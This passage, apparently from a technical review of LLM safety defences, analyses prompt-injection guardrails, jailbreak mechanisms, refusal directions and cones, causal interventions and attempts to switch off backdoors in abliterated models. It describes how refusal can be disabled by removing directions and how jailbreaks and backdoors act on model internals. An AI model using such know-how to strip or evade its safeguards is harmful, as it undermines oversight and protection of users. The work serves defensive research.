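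To test whether a guardrail can tell these cases apart, the researchers built 24 matched cases and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, because the original code was not available. Each case had one version in which the user supplied a required value, such as an account number, and another in which a legitimate tool supplied the same value for the same action. This harmless change of source shifted the score towards indicating an attack in all 24 cases, whichever of two models did the scoring. With Llama as the scorer, it moved the score by 1.18 on average, while replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one moved it by a further 0.53. A threshold set to avoid all false alarms caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

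This is strong evidence against treating the score as a measure of permission. It is weaker evidence against CausalArmor as a whole, because the 24 cases tested only the score, and a false alarm in CausalArmor leads to cleaning instead of a block. The cleaning model sees the user's request and is meant to keep factual data, so it may keep Alice's account number.

AttriGuard addresses this more directly, since its rewriting should remove only the commands and leave the account number in place. He et al. say it is not meant to cover cases where the user has handed over the decision, for example by telling the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

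Ahad and colleagues' tests of AttriGuard had mixed results. In 240 trials of each kind, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its language-model judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but more of them skipped the judge because the agent proposed exactly the same call after the rewriting. AttriGuard did much better in complete runs of 14 tasks. When the tool results contained conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The researchers had expected users to lose more of their authorised outcomes to the defence when there was conflicting text, but they found the opposite. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually went on to do what the user wanted. In the nine cases where it blocked an authorised call, the user never got the intended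 result.

The same objection applies to defences inside the model. HoS gives all untrusted text the same label, whether it is an attacker's command or an installation guide that the user asked the agent to follow. CounterSteer partly avoids this problem because its direction is weak or absent when the user has delegated the decision, but this lets through attacks that exploit the delegation. On gpt-oss-20b, every AgentDojo attack that got past CounterSteer was of this kind. In the banking tasks, the automatic attacker succeeded with a false item on a bill, which contains no instruction for either method to suppress.

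Russinovich therefore recommends combining CounterSteer with a check on where each tool-call argument came from. One such system, ROPE, accepts an argument in a sensitive call only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. It would accept an account number from the user's contact list if the user had mentioned the list, but not one from an unexpected email. It would still accept a false item on a bill the user asked the agent to pay, because the user named the bill.

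## Is harmfulness carried by neurons, directions or pathways?

Defences against jailbreaks make different assumptions about how a model represents harm. AlphaSteer pushes activations along a refusal direction, JPU and TraceRouter act on units along a route through the layers, and ASGuard rescales particular attention heads. A defence that acts on the wrong part of the model may still stop the attacks its developers tested, but there is less reason to expect it to stop others.

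### The case for directions

Steering and most probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. If this is right, a defender can measure a concept with a dot product and strengthen it by adding a vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* formalizes the hypothesis separately for a model's output words and its input text, and proves that the output version corresponds to linear probing and the input version to steering.

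There is good practical evidence that the directions have something to do with harm or refusal. The simple classifiers behind SafeInt recognised jailbreaks reliably, and Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on or off with a single direction.

But reading a concept is different from writing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that a model stores features by adding vectors and that a linear readout can recover them. Suppose a layer with two units stores feature A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1), and only one feature is present at a time. A linear readout that returns 0 for both A and B must also return 0 for C, because C's vector is the sum of the other two. A nonlinear readout that multiplies the two units' values returns 1 for C and 0 for A and B. So adding a vector might work for a concept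 that a linear probe reads badly.

### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two assumptions about how models represent concepts, both from a 2024 update on interpretability research at Anthropic. The first, composition as addition, is that the model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a longer vector means more of the same concept.

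In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector and added it to the activations at four strengths. Each strength steered the model only towards its own task, such as answering in a negative tone. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

This is possible because the later layers that read the activations are nonlinear. Suppose steering pushes an activation a distance s along some vector, and a later layer computes

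ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

The result is 0 at s = 1, 1 at s = 2, and 0 again from s = 3 upwards. A behaviour that depends on this quantity appears at strength 2 and disappears at strength 3, and other units with higher thresholds could produce a different behaviour there. Addition can fail in a similar way. Suppose three behaviours depend on ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the first two numbers of the activation:

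| Vector added | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Third behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These invented units may not resemble what happens in Hewitt's models, but they show that ordinary components are enough.

Developers who steer rely on both assumptions. When they strengthen a refusal vector, they expect more refusal, and when they add a refusal vector and an honesty vector, they expect both effects. If neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, a test at one strength is evidence only about nearby strengths, and developers have to test two steering defences together even if each works alone. Hewitt also cites earlier studies that found it difficult to steer several concepts reliably at once.

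Hewitt searched specifically for vectors with these odd properties, and one could object that the difference between two average activations might be a more natural object. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and fairly challenges anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it. But the experiments prove only that such vectors exist, not how often an ordinary refusal vector behaves like this. In the AlphaSteer tests, protection did grow with steering strength, though very unevenly.

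Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts, and that additive steering and linear probes work well. But Hewitt recommends relying on strong evaluations rather than building safety methods on the assumption of linearity.

### Cones of refusal directions

A developer can also search for a direction that scales well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing how it responds to harmless ones. They turn these conditions into losses and find the direction by gradient descent.

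Removing the trained directions had fewer side effects than removing the usual mean-difference directions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B scored 52.8 when unmodified, 48.7 with the mean-difference direction removed and 51.0 with the trained direction removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. The mean-difference direction therefore seems to capture something besides refusal, perhaps related to truthfulness.

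Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. They looked for perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂, …, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

also controls refusal. The set of all such combinations is a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions. If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), then (2, 1, 0) is in the cone and should work as a refusal direction, but (1, −1, 0) is outside it because one of its coefficients is negative.

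By definition, removing any one direction in the cone should disable refusal, so the directions don't act as backups for one another. Defenders have more vectors to steer with, but also more directions to protect. Bait-and-Recover, for example, hides one direction, and an attacker might find another in the cone. ReFAT might also give better protection if it removed different directions from the cone during training.

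Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose one layer writes a signal along x, and the next layer copies it to a perpendicular direction, y. Removing the signal along x then also removes the one along y. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which they call representational independence. It requires that intervening on one direction leave the other's role in later layers unaffected. They found several refusal directions that passed, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the angles alone.

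Hewitt's critics could raise the same objection here. Gradient descent can find directions that control refusal when someone intervenes on them, even if the model makes little use of them on ordinary prompts. The cones show that several interventions work, but they are weaker evidence about which directions a normal refusal uses.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Another possibility is that one direction represents harmful content and another represents the decision to refuse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separate them by ablating the attention heads most responsible for refusal and comparing the model's activations with and without those heads. In this invented example, the three numbers stand for harmful content, refusal, and a side effect of the heads that has nothing to do with safety:

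| Prompt | Heads working | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

With the heads ablated, subtracting the harmless activation from the harmful one gives (2, 0, 0), which represents recognition of harm. The heads contribute (0, 3, 1) on the harmful prompt and (0, 0, 1) on the harmless one. The difference, (0, 3, 0), represents refusal. Real activations are too noisy for simple subtraction, so Wu and colleagues train linear classifiers on these comparisons.

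The two directions pointed almost opposite ways in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and were nearly perpendicular in deep layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition and refusal separate as the text passes through the model, and that jailbreaks exploit this separation. The angle alone can't establish this, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too, and perpendicular directions can still affect each other.

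Their steering test is more informative, but its results are mixed. They wrote 100 prompts with both a harmless and a harmful reading and pushed the activations along the recognition direction. Llama-3.1-8B then interpreted 42% of the prompts as harmful, Mistral-7B 74% and Qwen2.5-7B 96%. Llama refused fewer than a tenth of the prompts it interpreted as harmful and answered the rest with a warning, so it usually recognised harm without refusing. Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted as harmful, so in those two models stronger recognition of harm still usually led to refusal.

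The refusal direction also promoted different words in different models. Wu and colleagues found that it made legal terms more likely in Llama and words of caution more likely in Mistral, but mostly promoted fragments of code in Qwen. A defence that relies on a readable refusal signal may therefore work for some model families but not others.

### Heads that still register harm

If a model can still recognise harm when it fails to refuse, a defence might be able to use that recognition. Yin and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that jailbreaks suppress some attention heads while others still register harm, and they measured how much of the signal survives. They worked backwards through the weights from the refusal direction in a middle layer to calculate how much each earlier head adds to it. They then compared three kinds of prompt: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused,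 and the same harmful requests inside jailbreaks that succeeded. Few jailbreaks succeeded, so about 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

Of the 416 heads analysed in Llama-3, 80 responded to harmful requests in much the same way with or without the jailbreak, 21 added less to the refusal signal under the jailbreak, and 17 added more. Llama-2 had a similar division, with 43, 20 and 19 heads out of 480 in the same three groups.

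The heads that weakened and those that strengthened reacted similarly to the words of the harmful request. But the jailbreak text around the request typically lowered the first group's contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second group's by about as much.

During successful jailbreaks, refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell to an average of 56% of its level for plainly harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered it by a further 18% and 14% respectively, so these heads are one of several sources of the remaining activity. This refines the account behind ReFAT, in which jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, because they apparently don't need to erase it.

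The most direct use of this finding is a detector that reads the surviving signal and triggers a refusal when the model fails to refuse. Yin and colleagues built one that needs no training. It combines the most informative activations from a broad set of components, including many outside the two groups of heads. On Llama-3-8B, its average F1 score over ten datasets of harmful and harmless prompts was 0.888. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Counting the model's own refusals as detections gave 0.797, and WildGuard, a separately trained safety classifier, scored 0.880. On Gemma-2B, the detector scored 0.853, compared with 0.470 for the model's own refusals. It scored only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B, so the signal is easier to read in some models than in others.

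A defence could instead strengthen the heads that jailbreaks weaken, but the next attack may weaken others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) measured the combined influence of the eight most influential safety heads for each prompt in Llama-2. Jailbreaks consistently reduced this influence, but different attacks weakened different heads. This favours spreading safety across more heads during training rather than repairing the few that one known attack exploits.

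These studies don't treat heads and directions as alternatives. Yin and colleagues used a refusal direction to find their heads, and left out the MLPs. They note that the same method could start from several directions in a refusal cone.

### What single neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that many researchers gave up too soon on single neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. They point out that a neuron's function depends on both what activates it and the fixed vector it then adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to prompts about a password-cracking tool and to prompts about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is the Gospel of John.

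In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving a neuron to most other layers also left the meaning of its output roughly the same. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, calling neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons, a unit of analysis that much of the field had dismissed, on safety tasks. They selected neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and their contributions to the output. Steering with the selected neurons' output vectors needed no labelled data or extra training and worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text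 better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The result also concerns directions, because Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron's output vector is the direction, and its activation determines when and how strongly that vector is added. A defender who steers with the vector uses the direction without the gate. A neuron-level defence usually silences the neuron instead, and the steering results don't show that this would stop harmful output. Silencing the "John" neuron would affect answers about the Gospel as well as answers about password cracking. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

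Neurons may be most useful for checking what another defence has done. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of public models before and after unlearning of hazardous computer-security knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, presumably because text on the hazardous subject triggers poor performance. This strengthens the earlier evidence that RMU leaves some knowledge recoverable, and it illustrates how a model's output can change while most of what produced it stays in place.

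### Why the route matters

What a neuron or direction represents doesn't determine its effect on a particular answer. In May 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, described a test with ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group appeared similar in what activated them and which words they promoted, but only one changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", the group had three features that looked as if they might represent blue. A feature's connections to later parts of the model helped predict whether suppressing it would change the answer.

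This is the best general argument for pathways, and it fits Hewitt's results, since in both cases a signal's effect depends on the components that read it. But the test used innocuous facts. The evidence for harmful content comes mainly from defences such as TraceRouter, which stopped more attacks when it suppressed a whole pathway than when it suppressed only the source units, though suppressing the pathway also changed more units.

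### Changing the data to suit linear methods

Linear methods can fail completely when harmfulness depends on how two numbers combine. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are harmful, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are harmless, and all four are equally common. Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives a defender no direction to use. Multiplying the two numbers separates the groups, giving 1 for every harmful pair and −1 for every harmless pair.

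Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, found a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in real activations. They attribute the high success rates of some jailbreaks against linear interventions to such curved boundaries. They also present a theorem that if a transformation must remove every trace of a nonlinear concept, the least damaging choice is to replace every activation with the overall average, which also destroys all useful information.

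The theorem is too strong as printed, and the example above is a counterexample. Setting the second number to zero leaves (1, 0) or (−1, 0), each as likely for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, so no trace of harmfulness remains. This moves each activation by a distance of 1, whereas replacing them all with (0, 0) moves each by about 1.41 and loses the first number as well. Erasing a concept can still do damage when the same numbers also carry useful information, and the amount of damage depends on how the model arranges the two.

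Yang and colleagues try to concentrate information about harm in a few directions, so that linear interventions can act on it. Their method, COCA (Concept Concentration), rewrites the training data so that the model reasons about a request before answering it. For a question about evading the police, the rewritten answer explains what the request involves, names "evading law enforcement" as an unsafe concept, checks for such concepts and then refuses. GPT-4o writes these annotations, and the model learns to produce them through ordinary fine-tuning.

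The COCA paper derives that training concentrates the information in this way for a simplified model that first predicts the concept and then the response, but acknowledges that a real language model lacks these two separate output stages. In the paper's experiments, COCA made several linear interventions more effective against both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, while the models kept their performance on mathematics and code. Tidier geometry may not fully explain these results, because writing that a request involves illegal activity could itself lead a model to refuse, whatever its activations look like.

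COCA and the experiment by Labunets, in which varied opening words spread refusal over more directions, suggest that the geometry of a model's representation of harm depends partly on its training data. If so, whether neurons, directions or pathways carry harmfulness may differ between language models, and a developer can influence this in a new model through its training data.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

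Most existing studies test only one kind of component, so each can produce evidence for the kind it tests. A fairer experiment would use a single model and a set of jailbreaks that succeed on it. The researchers would use half the jailbreaks to find a direction for harmful content, the neurons that write most strongly along it, and the later units those neurons affect. They would then run two tests on the other half.

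In the first, they silence the neurons but add back the component along the direction that the silenced neurons would have supplied. In the second, they leave the neurons on but hide their output from the traced later units, while every other component still receives it. The three hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| What carries harmfulness | Neurons silenced, direction restored | Output hidden from traced units |
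|---|---|---|
| A direction | Harmful answer returns | Harmful answer continues |
| The particular neurons | Harmful answer stays away | Harmful answer continues |
| A pathway | Either result is possible | Harmful answer stops |

Both tests need controls. Blocking the neurons' output to an equal number of other later units with equally strong activations would show whether the effect is specific to the traced route. The interventions should also change the residual stream by similar amounts and do similar damage on harmless prompts, since a larger disturbance can stop a harmful answer by breaking the model. Restoring the direction at several strengths would reveal the effect Hewitt found, and repeating the test with a refusal cone would show whether a single direction was too narrow.

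Real models will probably give partial results. The direction might restore perhaps 60% of the harmful answers, and blocking the route might stop half of them. Those proportions would still be more useful to a developer than the present comparisons. Researchers would have to measure them separately for each kind of harm, because circuit breakers trained only on cybercrime gave little protection against requests for misinformation, and the two harms may not depend on the same neurons, directions or pathways.

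## Does locating a behaviour show where to intervene?

Knowing what carries harmfulness would still not be enough to build a defence. If silencing a component stops the harmful answers, that component matters for those answers. A defender also needs to know that the model normally uses this component to produce them, that no other component will take over its role, and that changing it works better than changing something else. Papers on causal-flow defences usually measure the effect of silencing and assume the other three conditions hold.

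### Measuring a causal effect

The simplest measure is the average causal effect, which Zhao and colleagues adopt in their December 2025 survey of causal methods:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, x indicates whether the component is on or off, and E is the average over prompts. "Do" means that the researcher sets x instead of observing it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 jailbreak prompts with a head on, and to 20 with the head set to zero. The effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Observing that the head is active during harmful answers would be weaker evidence, because the jailbreak might activate the head and cause the harmful answer by separate routes.

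Causal mediation measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, run a model on a harmful prompt and on a harmless one with nearly the same wording. They then repeat the harmful run with a component's activations copied from the harmless run. The component's indirect effect is

IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

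Each P is a set of next-token probabilities, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences over all tokens. In this invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Run | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" | Distance from harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Harmful, patched | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The indirect effect is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the component accounts for about 43% of the difference between the two runs. But most of that difference reflects refusal. The component helps the model refuse, so suppressing it because of its high score would make the model less safe. Ganguli and Moraffah take a positive score to mean that a component contributes to harmful output, which makes sense only if the model answers the harmful prompt.

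### Early layers in one study, late layers in another

Zhao and colleagues intervened on tokens, layers, neurons and whole representations in Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing a single token with padding could lower the success rate of GCG jailbreaks from 100% to between 24% and 30%. AutoDAN jailbreaks, which are fluent text and depend less on particular tokens, still succeeded 64% to 72% of the time.

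The other three interventions tested what refusal depends on, using plain harmful requests that the models normally refused. Removing consecutive layers made the models answer 91% to 93% of these requests. Zeroing selected neurons made them answer 47% to 58%, and shifting the activations a long way towards those of harmless prompts made them answer 93% to 96%. These results show that the interventions can break refusal, but not that a defender could strengthen it by intervening at the same places.

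Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms are concentrated in layers 2 to 12 and in 1% to 2% of neurons. The evidence for the layers is fairly good. On Llama-2, removing a run of consecutive layers that included layer 2 broke refusal for about 76% of the requests, while layers 19 to 32 had almost no effect. The overall rate of 91% to 93% is less informative, because it includes every request for which removing any run changed the outcome. A 32-layer model has 63 runs of one or two layers, so if each removal independently broke refusal only 4% of the time, about 92% of requests would count.

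The figure for neurons is weaker. The researchers selected neurons whose weights in a simple classifier had a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5. About 1.2% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out, so the cut-off would select roughly this share of neurons even if the weights were noise. A comparison with the same number of random neurons would have shown whether the selected ones were special, but the paper reports none.

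The same paper contains a direct test of whether a behaviour's location predicts where to intervene. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered when the researchers intervened on only some of its layers.

| Layers | Selected neurons zeroed | Activations shifted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8 | 92.8 |
| 2–8 | 10.8 | 66.8 |
| 12–18 | 8.0 | 58.4 |
| 22–28 | 0.4 | 54.8 |

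Shifting the activations in layers 22 to 28 worked on more than half of the requests, nearly as many as in the middle layers, even though removing layers or zeroing neurons suggests that these late layers hardly matter for refusal. A researcher who used removal or zeroing to decide where to steer would have wrongly ruled them out.

Zhao and colleagues also used their measurements to detect jailbreaks. The neuron-level detector, which applies trained classifiers to activations without intervening on the model, had F1 scores of at least 0.977. Detectors that removed layers and measured the effect did worse, scoring between 0.71 and 0.92, and took 16 to 20 times as long. The test was fairly easy because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions.

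Ganguli and Moraffah instead locate harmful generation in the late layers, mainly in the MLPs, and found that most attention blocks had almost no effect. They studied six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both studies included a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two tests measure different things, and both results could be right if early layers detect a harmful request and late layers use that information to produce a reply, as Ganguli and Moraffah suggest.

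Their measurements are hard to interpret, however. They describe replacing a layer's hidden states at every token position. If that covered the whole residual stream, the later layers would receive the same input as in the harmless run, and replacing the states at any layer would have the largest possible effect. The effects they report are near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last one, so the replacement was probably partial. In the one pair of prompts they examine closely, the intervention changed the most likely next token from "calor" to words such as "shelter". Neither looks like the start of a refusal or of a harmful answer.

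They also used their findings to build a defence that steers the three layers with the largest effects towards a "harmless" representation. It improved protection by only about 4%, and they don't report results for the same steering at three other layers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a shift towards harmless prompts made models comply with harmful requests. The two vectors evidently do different things despite their similar descriptions, so a developer has to test what a vector does at the chosen layer instead of relying on its name.

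### Finding a fact and changing it

The best-known test of whether location predicts successful editing concerns factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, recalls correctly. It located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

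For the city where the Space Needle stands, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, the tracing effect would be

(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

The researchers then used ROME, a method that changes one layer's weights, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing therefore did not help the researchers choose which layer to edit.

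One weakness is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Erasing a fact is the closest of these goals to removing harmful knowledge, and tracing was no more useful for it.

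Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override the stored version. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the information is during an ordinary run, which can differ from where an edit can alter the output. They caution that their results cover short factual sentences and two fairly small models. Refusal may be different, since it is a single behaviour that applies to many requests.

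### Random heads can work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests truthfulness, a behaviour more closely related to safety. Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same method at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Across 16 such random selections, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Many papers would have concluded from this result alone that truthfulness is located in those heads.

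Wang and Veitch suspected that the steering method favoured the probed heads, because the probes and the vectors came from the same activations. They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The edit at the probed heads now worked about as well as training the whole model, but so did edits at many of the random sets. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough alone, although none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

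Probes find heads that correlate with truthfulness, and a causal method might find better ones. The experiment is still a problem for any defence that claims to have located a behaviour because training an intervention there works. ASGuard is one example. Ablating the heads it located did little, and training scaling factors helped even when the heads were random.

The result also shows why comparing with one random component is not enough. If about a fifth of all heads work, as in this sample, a single random head will fail about 79% of the time and make the located head look special. The chance that ten random heads all fail is (19/24)¹⁰, or about 10%.

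### Routes the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed through a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose a layer's activation is (2, 0) on a harmful prompt and (−2, 0) on a harmless one. Later layers don't use the first number, but they cause a refusal if the second is above 1. In ordinary runs the second number is always zero, so the model's usual refusals must come from somewhere else.

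A researcher now patches the direction (1, 1) from the harmful run into the harmless one. The component along this direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, which is 2 in the harmful run and −2 in the harmless one. The patch therefore adds (2, 2), giving (0, 2), and the model refuses the harmless prompt. The direction only appears to carry refusal, because it combines the first number, which differs between the prompts but has no effect, with the second, which could cause refusal but is the same for both prompts.

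A developer who only wants refusals might accept this, since the model still refuses, though by an unusual route. The mistake matters more for a defence meant to suppress a behaviour. Removing the direction from the harmful run gives (1, −1), but the model still refuses, because its usual refusal does not depend on either number. A defence that removes a direction found by patching might likewise leave harmful behaviour intact.

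Makelov and colleagues found the effect in real models, both in a name task and in factual recall. They suggest that it also explains the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit like ROME's can create such a dormant route in a layer that does not store the fact. However, they also found a direction that the model does use in the name task, and they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

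Other researchers disputed how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general problem in terms of hidden pathways, which are units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural activations but affect behaviour under an intervention. An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range can be harmless, but it can also trigger a hidden pathway and mislead researchers about how the model works.

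Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which interventions had relied on them. The tests used simple grammar tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she".

In models with easily visible planted pathways, a direction trained to change the pronoun depended mainly on those pathways for between 81% and 100% of its successes. Checking whether the altered activation lay close to natural ones did not reveal this dependence. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing at telling misleading interventions from genuine ones, because the misleading ones tended to lie closer to natural activations.

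Liu and Chen's own check forces neurons further downstream back into their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If the preference falls from 4 to 1 and a typical preference is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, which suggests that the intervention depended on unnatural activity. The check worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

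The check gave more reassuring results in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers barred the trained direction from using the main directions in the activations, about 30% did. Ordinary patching may therefore be less misleading than the planted pathways suggest, but the check would miss some cases, and nobody seems to have applied it to refusal. It would suit steering defences well, because a developer could force later neurons into the range they have during ordinary refusals and see whether the steered model still refuses.

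### When other components take over

Hidden pathways can make an unimportant component look important, and self-repair, in which backup heads take over, can hide an important one. If head B takes over whenever head A is inactive, each has an average causal effect of zero, although the model needs at least one of them to produce the harmful answer. Testing every pair would reveal this, but 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and a third head might back up the other two, which pairwise tests would miss.

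The neuron results from Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. Zeroing the selected neurons separately in the early, middle and late layer groups broke refusal for 10.8%, 8.0% and 0.4% of requests, a total of 19.2%. Zeroing them in all layers broke it for 46.8%. Some of the gap may come from the 11 layers outside the three groups, but the researchers also attribute the limited effect of zeroing neurons to redundancy. Redundancy of this kind protects refusal against damage and, for the same reason, makes harmful behaviour harder to suppress.

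A separate problem is that several locations can each be sufficient without being backups for one another. Intervening on any one of five single heads made Alpaca-7B truthful while the rest of the model ran normally. Likewise, a circuit that passes a causal test may be one of several that would pass, so finding it doesn't show that a defence has to act there.

### Switching off backdoors in sixteen models

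These problems affected a recent practical defence, which tried to remove backdoors by steering. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Since the weights already differ from the original model's, a user could hardly tell whether the uploader had also added a backdoor.

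In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Anthropic had earlier described simple probes for catching "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour. Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the same six questions Anthropic had used, then steered the models along it. This should have switched off the backdoors if a direction that reveals the hidden behaviour also controls it.

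Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Strong enough steering in any direction can stop a backdoor by disrupting the model, so without the random directions for comparison, a drop in backdoor behaviour might have looked like evidence for the probe direction.

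A direction built from the trigger itself did better, so the failure shows only that this probe direction was the wrong one to use, not that steering can't affect backdoors. But a user worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a model's internals, knowing what the backdoor makes the model do. They succeeded with artificially simple backdoors but not with more realistic ones. In a 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

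Comparing a model with its original version may be more promising. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models with planted backdoors, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Abliterated models often have a public original to compare against, although the comparison would also pick up the changes that removed refusal. This approach uses location to decide what to investigate, which requires weaker evidence than choosing where to steer.

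### Controls, and a test that would settle the question

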